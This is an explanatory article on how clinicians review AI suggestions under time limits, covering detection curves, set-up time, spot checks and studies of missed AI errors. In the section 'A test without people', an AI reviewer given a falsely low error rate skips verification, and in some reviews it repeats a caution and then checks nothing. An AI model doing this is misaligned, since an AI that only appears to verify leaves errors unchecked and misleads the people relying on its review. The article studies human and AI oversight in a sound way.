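# Human review of AI suggestions in clinical work when time is limited

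## What does a clinician who reviews AI suggestions have to do, and how much time is there?

In clinical review of AI output, doctors, nurses and other clinicians check what an AI system has produced for a patient's care. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, draft answers to patients' messages, write up visits and warn of dangerous illness. An *AI suggestion* is any such output that a clinician may accept, change or reject. The *reviewer* is the clinician who checks it, before or after it takes effect.

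The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the clinician's role is changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It warns that this depends on people reviewing consistently and well, which they do not always do. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, gathered 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis and only 11 concerned notes, coding and other paperwork. In all 11, a person had to review the output and sign it off.

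Clinicians fit this checking into days that were already full. The problem is how to arrange it to remove the most errors in the time available.

### Four kinds of review

A nasogastric tube is a thin feeding tube that staff pass through the nose into the stomach. If it goes into the airway instead, feed can enter the lungs, so staff may check its position on a chest X-ray. Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) studied this check in a UK hospital in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*. They cite research in which up to 3% of tubes ended up in the airways, with complications in up to 40% of those cases. If an AI system reports that the tube is well placed, the reviewer has to check this against the image by following the tube down to its tip. Earlier X-rays can help, but most of the evidence is on one screen.

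A clinician who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient has to look at more than one screen, because they must compare the draft with the patient's message, the chart and medical knowledge. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in Groningen who could start their answers from a draft by GPT-4, a large language model (software that generates text). The model received the patient's message and only selected items from the chart, such as allergies and medication. One patient had caught norovirus, a stomach infection, and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, because the virus can stay in the stool that long. The clinician's own answer advised four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut) and explained what would happen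 if the value was high. The draft wasn't absurd, but to improve it the clinician had to know what the sample was for.

Draft notes often come from an AI scribe, which records the consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to write the note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one speech recogniser turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. The reviewer must compare the note with what people said in the room, and may have to do so from memory because some products delete the recording. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't in the note. The paper reports invented content in 1.47% of note sentences, and relevant content missing from the note for 3.45% of transcript sentences. For a discharge summary, which tells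 the next doctor what happened in hospital, the reviewer must check the draft against the record of the whole stay.

An alert or a proposed diagnosis requires the reviewer to look furthest beyond the suggestion itself. The Epic Sepsis System uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate whether a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and opens a warning in the record. The reviewer has to check the warning against the chart and the patient's condition at the bedside. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed five doctors and five nurses in Chicago who received these alerts. The clinicians could not review the chart inside the alert window, could not reopen an alert after closing it, and often could not tell what had triggered it.

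### Seconds per item

The usual figure for time spent on the inbox comes from *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), which cites 1.5 hours a day for about 150 messages in primary care, or 36 seconds each. *Higher electronic health record burden among women physicians in academic ambulatory medicine* (Bessen, Tackett and colleagues, 2025) reports newer data from 187 physicians at Johns Hopkins in 2022 and 2023. These physicians received far fewer messages, 16 to 27 a day, but their mean time per completed message was still only 36 to 56 seconds, depending on the specialty. Both figures cover all messages, including test results and notifications; a written answer to a patient takes longer.

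Other researchers have timed the same task with and without an AI suggestion. Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays twice, the second time with the AI's findings already listed (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, 2026). Murray, Ha and colleagues filmed nine Ontario family doctors seeing simulated patients (*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, 2026). Takayama, Sado and colleagues randomised eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, using invented patient records, and 17 finished (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 2026).

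| Task | With AI suggestion | Without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray report, all films | 32 s | 2 min | Sridharan and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray report, films the AI classed as normal | 12 s | 2 min | Sridharan and colleagues |
| Reply to a patient (at least a tenth of the wording matching the draft) | 153 s | 157 s | Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues |
| Visit note, from end of visit to finished note | 209 s | 155 s | Murray and colleagues |
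| Discharge summary | about 387 s | about 446 s | Takayama and colleagues |
| Discharge referral letter | about 223 s | about 170 s | Takayama and colleagues |

The table mixes medians, means and model estimates, so it gives only orders of magnitude. Only the X-ray readers clearly saved time. Some of that was probably time saved on typing, since the tool turned accepted findings into report text. Familiarity may also have helped, because the AI session always came second, on films the radiologists had seen four weeks before. Sridharan and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy, so their data cannot show whether twelve seconds is long enough for a normal film.

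Radiologists also read quickly without AI. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, includes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds with AI. All the time saved came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing. German mammography data show a similar pattern. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. Some of this difference is sensible because normal images are easier to read, but it also means that reviewers spend the least time on the images where a finding the AI missed would be.

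When AI drafts text, it mostly shifts clinicians' time from one step to another. In Groningen, clinicians who used the draft took 53 seconds to begin their reply and 74 seconds to write it, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The family doctors in Ontario no longer typed during the visit, which cut their total typing from 329 seconds to 99, but afterwards they waited for the note, scrolled through it and edited it. According to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, reading 248 AI-written notes once at average speed would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds a note, not including time to check them against anything.

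Alerts get the least time. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took about 71 hours of staff time, or about five seconds each. Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, measured a median of seven seconds for a pop-up about antibiotic choice. A fixed rule triggers that pop-up, not an AI model, but the clinician faces the same decision to accept or override. Seven seconds is enough time to read a recommendation and click, but not to open a chart.

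The *set-up time* is the part of each review spent opening and understanding the case before checking can begin. None of these researchers cleanly separated it from the checking itself. The 53 seconds in Groningen, for example, cover the patient's message, the draft and any look at the chart. The *review budget* is the total reviewer time, or number of reviews, available for a set of AI suggestions.

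### Before or after, every case or some

In Groningen, a clinician had to review each draft before it could go out. Review before an output takes effect can stop an error from reaching the patient, but it delays the output. Review afterwards causes no delay, but it can only limit the harm or prevent the next error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, and slower oversight of results pooled over days or weeks, which can lead to retraining or redesign of the system.

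A hospital must also decide whether reviewers see every case or only some. It can select cases at random or by a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a suggestion is to be wrong. The remaining suggestions wait or, where the law allows, the hospital can *auto-accept* them, so that they take effect without a clinician's review. The German mammography researchers analysed a hypothetical scenario of this kind, in which the 56.7% of examinations that the AI had tagged as normal went unread.

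A rule that clinicians check everything does not ensure that they do. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documents at least weekly. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. These figures are self-reported, so they are unlikely to understate how much users check. Clinicians also don't always choose which items to review first. Six of the 11 interviewed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* did not rank their ordinary messages, mainly for lack of time, and several worked from top to bottom.

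### Counting what review achieves

The effect of review comes down to a short piece of accounting:

**errors corrected = errors in the reviewed cases × share noticed × share of those properly corrected − errors the reviewer introduces**

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 contain an error. A reviewer has time to review 600 of them, picked at random, and so sees about 30 of the errors. The reviewer notices 15 of these and properly corrects 12, but introduces two new errors, so review leaves ten fewer errors overall. An *escaped error* is an AI error still present when someone uses the output. Here there are 38: 20 in suggestions nobody reviewed, 15 that the reviewer missed, and three that the reviewer noticed but did not correct properly.

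The sum counts all errors equally, though some are more serious than others. It is better to count clinically relevant errors than typing mistakes. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked only about clinically relevant errors, meaning those that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected in the record.

The design of the review affects each term. The number of errors in the reviewed cases depends on how many cases the reviewer opens and how well the risk score selects them. The share of these errors that the reviewer notices is the *detection rate*, which depends partly on time. The *detection curve* gives the chance of noticing an error that is present as a function of the time spent looking.

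Detection also depends on how much the reviewer relies on the AI. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and AHRQ notes that time pressure and high workload make it worse. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice, such as a doctor who starts feeding through a tube in the airway because the AI classified it as well placed. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no prompt, such as a doctor who does not consider sepsis because no alert appeared. (A fact missing from a draft note is an omission by the AI. It leads to an omission error when the reviewer fails to act on that fact because it was not in the draft.) *Anchoring* is a related tendency to favour the first answer one sees, whether or not it is right. Designers try to counter it with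 *cognitive forcing*, which makes the reviewer think before accepting a suggestion, for example by recording their own answer first. Unnoticed errors are not recorded, so a hospital that wants to know its detection rate may deliberately place a known mistake, called a *seeded error*, in the queue.

A clinician who notices a problem still has to correct it. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that a user can answer yes to an alert about a possible problem, sign, and move on without going back to the earlier screen to fix it. In this clinician's view, the alerts that work best bring up the right order, ready to sign.

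Clinicians also have to delete the AI findings they reject, a step that is easy to forget. In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one AI finding from 46.7% of the films and added one to 3.1%. The researchers report the removals as a sign of active oversight, but they had no CT scans or tissue samples to show who was right, so some of the deleted findings may have been real. Gaube and colleagues say more generally that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

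All of this takes up the same limited time. A reviewer who spends longer on one film reads fewer films, and having to record an answer before seeing the AI's takes seconds that could have gone into checking the AI's answer. While a doctor properly rewrites one discharge summary, the next one goes unread.

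## In a fixed time, is it better to check more cases or to check each one longer?

A reviewer who doesn't have time to check every AI suggestion thoroughly can check all of them briefly or check some of them for longer. Checking all of them finds more errors if cases take no time to set up and the reviewer finds less with each extra minute on a case. Neither condition is safe to assume in a clinic, because every case takes some time to set up, and some errors become apparent only after the reviewer has read for a while. Each of these favours fewer, longer reviews, and even a few seconds of set-up time can change the answer.

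To keep the sums simple, suppose that every case is equally likely to contain an error, so that a reviewer who cannot open them all may as well pick at random. (With a good risk score the reviewer could do better than random.)

### The detection curve

The simplest detection curve comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes it from a report that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy in 1946, and applies it to checking AI drafts:

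**s(t) = 1 − exp(−t/κ)**

Here t is the time spent looking, in minutes, and the constant κ (kappa) is the mean time to find an error that is present. The curve is based on the assumption that the chance of finding a still-undetected error in the next minute is the same however long the reviewer has already looked.

With κ = 2 minutes, a reviewer finds 39% of errors in the first minute. In the second minute they find 39% of the remaining errors, or 24% of the original total, and the third minute adds 14%. Each minute turns up fewer errors because fewer remain, even though the reviewer has not slowed down or tired. The reviewer has found 63% of the errors after two minutes, 86% after four and 95% after six.

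### Sixty drafts in an hour

Suppose a doctor has 60 minutes to review 60 AI drafts, six of which contain one error each, and κ is again 2 minutes. If the doctor spends one minute on each draft, they find 39% of the six errors, or 2.36 on average. If they instead spend three minutes on each of 20 random drafts, they find 78% of the errors in those drafts, but those drafts contain only two errors on average, so they find 1.55. Tripling the time per draft roughly doubles the chance of finding an error in it, but on average two thirds of the errors are in drafts the doctor never opens.

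Now suppose each draft also needs 0.75 minutes of set-up. A doctor who opens all 60 spends 45 minutes on set-up, has 15 seconds left to check each draft, and finds 0.71 errors. A doctor who opens 20 spends 15 minutes on set-up, has 2.25 minutes to check each draft, and finds 1.35 errors.

| Drafts opened | Errors found, no set-up time | Errors found, 0.75 min set-up each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.36 | 0.71 |
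| 40 | 2.11 | 1.25 |
| 27 | 1.81 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

With set-up time, the doctor does best by opening about 27 drafts and checking each for about a minute and a half. Opening anywhere from 20 to 40 gives a similar result, but opening all 60 halves the number of errors found. Even the best plan finds 40% fewer errors than the doctor could find with no set-up time, so making drafts quicker to open would help more than any choice of how many to open. In this example, once set-up takes more than about 11 seconds per draft, the doctor finds more errors by leaving some unopened.

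In general, the best length of review is the one with the highest chance of finding an error divided by the total time per case, including set-up. The reviewer then opens as many cases as fit. If there is no set-up time and detection follows the exponential curve, the shortest look has the highest ratio, so the reviewer should spread the time over every case. Set-up time makes very short looks inefficient. The error rate does not affect the best length if it is the same for every case. At either 1% or 20%, the doctor would still open about 27 drafts, but would find more errors at 20%.

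A slow start can favour longer checks, just as set-up time does. The reviewer of a discharge summary may have to read most of it before noticing that the medication list does not fit the diagnosis. Suppose that the chance of having found an error after t minutes is 1 − exp(−(t/2)²), so that the reviewer finds 22% of errors in the first minute and another 41% in the second. Even with no set-up time, the reviewer then finds an average of 1.33 errors by spending one minute on each of the 60 drafts, and 1.79 by spending three minutes on each of 20.

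These sums count only errors found, not false alarms, and assume that 33 drafts can be left unopened. In a hospital that requires a clinician to sign every draft, those 33 have to wait until the reviewer has another hour or someone else can review them.

### How long is one draft worth?

The doctor in the example had a fixed hour. Lijo, an independent researcher, instead asks how long someone should check a draft if they can put a value on the errors they miss. The answer depends on the AI's error rate (q), the minutes needed to correct an error on the spot (R), and the minutes lost later to a missed error (c).

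Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute later. At the start of a review, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is roughly q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate is above a threshold:

**threshold error rate = κ / (c − R)**

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, and costs ten hours if it escapes. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI makes errors less often than that, checking costs more time than it saves. Above the threshold, the best checking time is

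**best checking time = κ × ln(q / threshold)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a 2% error rate this comes to about four minutes and at 10% to about twelve. Every tenfold rise in the error rate adds the same 11.5 minutes.

A reviewer who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, the threshold rate, as long as the AI's own error rate is above that. When the AI improves, the reviewer checks less, so the work gets faster but not more accurate. When errors are quicker to find, the threshold is lower and fewer errors get through.

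In the model, a reviewer who is unsure of the AI's error rate does better to overestimate it than to underestimate it. Suppose the AI errs in 20% of drafts, but the reviewer believes the rate is 2%. They save about 12 minutes a draft but let through ten times as many errors as they should. Once the later consequences of those errors are included, they lose about 33 minutes a draft. A reviewer who believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes.

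For these formulas, Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that detection follows the exponential curve, and that a corrected draft is sound. He also assumes that the reviewer picks the checking time that minimises total time, including time lost later, and keeps to it instead of stopping at the first error. When Lijo tried detection curves that started faster or slower than the exponential, checking time no longer grew with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors was no longer constant. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of drafts with an escaped error rises slightly as the AI gets better, from 0.60% at a 30% error rate to 0.84% at 2%. Whatever the shape of the detection curve, a reviewer who over-trusts the AI by underestimating its error rate never checks longer or catches more errors than one who estimates it correctly.

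The model includes no set-up time for a review, so the best check just above the threshold lasts a few seconds. If each case takes 0.75 minutes to open, the threshold in Lijo's example rises from 0.85% to about 1.4%, and the shortest check worth making lasts about two and a half minutes. As with the 60 drafts, a quick glance doesn't justify the time spent opening the case.

In medicine, the hardest value to set is c, the number of hours an escaped error counts as. Ten hours may be reasonable for a wrong figure in a business report, but it is hard to say how much of a doctor's time is equivalent to feed entering a patient's lungs. The choice matters because counting an escaped error as 100 hours instead of ten lowers the threshold to 0.08%.

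### A test without people

Lijo tested two predictions on AI reviewers: that checking rises with the error rate, and that over-trust makes review faster but worse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that another AI had drafted from company accounts. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time overall once more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

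When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews. At a 2% error rate it looked up none in three reviews out of four, and from 10% upwards it always looked up all nine. The smooth logarithmic rise in checking as the error rate rose appeared only in the average across reviews. Partial checks would have been useful, since the model caught 32% of the planted errors with a budget of one lookup and 48% with three. With nine it caught all of them, whereas on the exponential curve some errors always remain.

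The prediction about over-trust held up better. Lijo told the model that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The model then made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It recognised errors just as well when it looked, correcting the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. Warning the model to treat the stated track record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it repeated the warning and then checked nothing.

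This result is weak evidence about clinicians, because the test covered one model on one kind of task, and the model's instructions stated the costs. A doctor usually isn't given an error rate or a list of costs, and may act quite differently under a deadline.

### Checking part of a long document

The same choice comes up inside a single document. Suppose a discharge summary makes 40 factual claims, two of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check ten against the chart. If the reviewer picks the ten at random, the chance of missing both errors is

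**(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 56%**

so the reviewer finds at least one error 44% of the time. The chance of finding both is only 6%. These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises a wrong claim when checking it. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the 44% falls to 24%.

Checking all 40 claims briefly can find more or fewer errors than checking some of them for longer, depending on how long it takes to find the right place in the chart. Suppose the reviewer has ten minutes and needs one minute on average to spot that a claim is wrong. Spending fifteen seconds on each of the 40 claims finds 0.44 errors on average, while spending a minute on each of ten claims finds 0.32. But if the first ten seconds on each claim go to finding the right place in the chart, checking all 40 finds only 0.16 errors, while checking ten finds 0.28. A reviewer can save some of this time by grouping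 claims, for example by checking every laboratory value while the results page is open.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates the probability that a document is free of errors, given that it passed such a partial check. In the 40-claim example, suppose the reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the summary is clean or that it contains two errors. Finding ten claims correct raises the probability that it is clean from 50% to only 64%. The reviewer has to find 20 claims correct to reach 80%, and 27 to reach 90%.

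A fixed number of checks becomes less reliable as documents get longer. With two errors and five checks, Bańka and Chudziak found that a faulty document of 10 claims passed 22% of the time and one of 80 claims passed 88% of the time. The probability that a document which passed was clean fell from 82% to 53%, so passing was almost no evidence that a longer document was clean. If an AI pads a faulty draft with correct sentences, the draft is therefore more likely to pass, and reviewers can infer less from a pass. To keep the probability at 80%, the reviewer has to check five claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. The effect is much smaller if the number of errors grows with the length of the document. With one claim in five wrong, the probability fell only from 82% to 76%.

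Spot checks therefore work worst on long documents with few errors, and AI notes may well be such documents. At the rate mentioned earlier for AI scribes, 1.47% of sentences contain invented content, so a 40-sentence note would have about 0.6 such sentences on average.

Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on artificial documents assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. A program drew claims at random and read their labels, so it never misjudged a claim. Under those conditions the results were almost certain to match the formula, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't measure how well people check claims. It used no AI-written documents and counted every claim equally.

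Real reviewers also do not choose what to check at random, which may help them. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a study that tracked the gaze of 13 readers as they searched CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancer. On average, the readers looked at only 26.7% of the lung in about three and a quarter minutes, but that area contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the reader. Even so, the least successful reader recognised only 47 of the 100 nodules that had been within view.

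### What measured curves look like

The results for the 60 drafts, the checking threshold and the 40 claims are arithmetic, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. To find out whether the assumptions fit a given clinic, a hospital would need to measure how long its reviewers take to open a case, how quickly they find errors after that, whether they find errors more slowly at first, and how many errors they would miss however long they looked.

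A clinic cannot determine how review time affects accuracy from its records alone, because reviewers look longer at cases that seem suspicious. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that readers in a Norwegian breast-screening trial spent a median of 32 seconds on normal mammograms, 48 seconds on mammograms where they missed a cancer, and 88 to 106 seconds where they found one. These figures are not evidence that reading for 48 seconds causes misses. In a small comparison of routine reports, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, reading times were almost the same for reports with and without discrepancies (25.8 and 25.0 minutes for CT scans, 1.2 and 1.0 minutes for X-rays).

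Experimenters therefore have to set the viewing time themselves. In *Lung lesions* (1988), Oestmann, Greene and colleagues showed four observers chest X-rays from 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. They used four viewing times, the shortest a quarter of a second. According to Whitaker and Cox's summary of a four-observer study of this kind, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, readers found most obvious lesions in a brief flash but missed many subtle ones even with unlimited time. If so, one value of κ cannot describe both kinds of lesion, and the curve for subtle lesions levels off well below 100%.

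Spending more time on a case can also do harm. In *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, Nodine, Mello-Thoms and Kundel found that experienced readers of mammograms detected most lesions within 25 seconds. Searching longer found few new ones and raised the risk of error. Whitaker and Cox's study of 21 student radiographers hints that the same may be true of X-rays of injured limbs. Accuracy was 83% for students given 15 seconds per image, 78% for those given 30 seconds and 75% for those with no time limit, and the 15-second group raised the fewest false alarms. With seven students per group, the differences could easily be chance. Many papers on speed and error rest on a few radiologists reading a few images, according to a review by Muroff and Berlin cited in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

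#### Colonoscopy

The largest dataset concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel while slowly withdrawing a camera. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) analysed how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 31,780 examinations from seven Israeli units. The detection rate appears to rise slowly at first. An extra minute added 1.5 percentage points to the rate at four minutes, 3.9 at about eight and 1.2 at fifteen.

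But the recorded time includes removing growths, so finding one makes the examination longer. Khader and colleagues therefore also measured how long each of 107 doctors took when there was nothing to remove, and compared this with how often that doctor found adenomas across all patients. By this measure, detection showed no sign of a slow start and levelled off after about seven minutes.

The last two columns of the table use their figures to estimate the effect of set-up time. The median examination lasted 13.2 minutes and withdrawal took about half of that, so a doctor spends a little over six minutes before inspection starts.

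| Doctors, by speed | Mean inspection time | Patients with an adenoma found | Found per hour of inspection | Found per hour, with time before inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 3.6 min | 14.2% | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| Second | 5.6 min | 20.9% | 2.3 | 1.06 |
| Third | 6.9 min | 23.0% | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Slowest quarter | 8.6 min | 22.1% | 1.5 | 0.89 |

The fastest doctors find the most patients with adenomas per hour of inspection, but the two middle groups do best when the time before inspection is included, just as set-up time favoured longer reviews of the 60 drafts. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the time for preparing the patient and removing growths, and because the faster doctors may differ from the slower ones in skill as well as speed. A randomised trial that Khader and colleagues cite gives firmer evidence that time itself matters. Doctors in that trial found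 adenomas in 36.6% of patients when they took nine minutes and in 27.1% when they took six.

#### Cervical smears

Cervical screening is closer to the review of AI output, because a machine has already chosen what the person sees. An imaging system marks 22 places on each slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist who screens cells for signs of disease, looks at these places and decides whether to examine the whole slide. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) asked three cytotechnologists to speed up over eight weeks. They went from 88 slides a day to 118, and from 5.0 minutes a slide to 3.7. The share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Colleagues rescreened every slide and found that the three had missed 3.8% of the abnormal slides at the slower pace and 7.0% at the faster one, although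 with so few misses this difference could be chance.

Elsheikh later described a second study, which also had three cytotechnologists but used a different imaging system. The results were similar. Most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the places the machine had marked, but the cytotechnologist had not recognised them.

The faster pace was worse for each patient, but the three participants found slightly more abnormal slides per hour, about 1.35 compared with 1.25 at the slower pace, as calculated from the percentages. However, Elsheikh and colleagues had relieved them of their usual paperwork, which takes about a minute per slide. With that minute added back, the rates are 1.06 and 1.04, so the faster pace has almost no advantage.

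The paperwork may take even longer than that. For *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening* (2016), Renshaw, Underwood and colleagues timed 11 cytotechnologists on 550 slides. When the cytotechnologists looked only at the marked places, a slide took three minutes, and about 60% of that went on tasks away from the microscope. To finish such a slide in a fifth less time without cutting any of those tasks, they would have to halve the time spent looking.

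## How many AI errors do clinicians catch?

When clinicians review AI suggestions on screen with no special aid, they often miss more errors than they catch. In tests on drafted text, they caught anywhere from about one in six errors to about four in five. Part of this range comes from the type of error. In one trial, reviewers removed most statements that the record did not support but overlooked most of the plausible wrong terms. The rest comes from who the reviewers were, how many errors the researchers planted and what counted as catching one.

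### Replies and discharge documents

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each answer 18 simulated patient messages by editing and sending AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistyped drug name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) to a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

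Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft without changing anything. Since at least 65% left the error in, at least 20% must have edited the draft but still sent the error. Doctors may read and edit a draft without checking it for errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Junior clinicians did worse in a September 2026 study in the journal npj Digital Medicine. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations (false or invented statements) in medical information written by GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Reviewers with limited time ought to look harder where a missed error would do more harm, but these clinicians either did not or did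 so without finding more errors. The encounters were simulated and the participants were at the start of their careers, so experienced doctors might do better.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted in October, reports a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. The trial has the advantage of real patients and errors that nobody planted. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home. Staff assembled the discharge documents from a standard template for one group and edited a language model's drafts for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The model had made 22 additions that the record did not support, and clinicians removed 18. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only six.

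These numbers are small, and several errors may have come from the same draft or the same doctor. Even so, the gap between 82% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, the clinicians corrected 24 of the 44 errors (55%), but that figure depends on the mix of error types. If the model had made 40 wrong expansions and four unsupported additions, the same correction rate for each type would have given an overall rate of about 32%.

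The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they weren't simply signing them. The errors they left seem to have done little harm. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final medical records to be seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But a trial with 58 AI-drafted cases could easily have missed a rare serious error.

Editing can also make a draft worse. At a South Korean hospital, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 patients both by hand and by editing AI drafts. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that raters scored the edited notes at 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and the untouched drafts at 4.34. The physicians had apparently cut something the raters wanted to keep. The edited notes still scored higher than the ones written by hand, which received 4.03.

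### How many errors are there to find?

Biro and colleagues planted the errors in their study, so they knew how many there were. In ordinary AI notes, a person or program first has to find the errors, and the count depends heavily on how strict that reviewer is.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then compared each possible error with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. The largest groups of errors involved allergies and medicines, and names or sexes that the scribe had invented. One note recorded a paracetamol dose of up to two 500 mg tablets as 500 mg, half the amount. Another listed a blood-pressure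 drug instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps.

Fox and colleagues then took a fifth of the notes and changed only the instructions to the stricter of the two models. The model confirmed 9.3% of candidate errors when told to refute any it could defend refuting, and 79.0% when told to judge like an informal reader about to sign the note. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. A doctor who corrected one mistake in every note would therefore look very thorough by the strict count but careless by the lenient one.

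The census shows what errors reviewers face but not which ones they catch, because no clinician signed these notes. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), employees of a scribe company, that hints at how many errors clinicians catch. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the company's AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right and missed nothing, the clinicians noticed a problem in only about one in four faulty notes.

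That assumption is generous to the software. The company chose the two methods because they differed in sensitivity, so the true rate might lie between their results. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. In another preprint by some of the same authors, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

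Clinicians may also be too ready to accept a flag. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge a mixture of confirmed and rejected candidates without telling them which were which, and they accepted 45 of 46 as real errors. This could mean that nearly all of them were real or, as the researchers acknowledge, that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a system has flagged.

### Image readings

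Radiology has the longest record of experiments with wrong AI suggestions. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks). The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

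*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results by radiologists' level of experience. When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Because these drops are measured against results with correct suggestions, they include the loss of helpful advice as well as automation bias.

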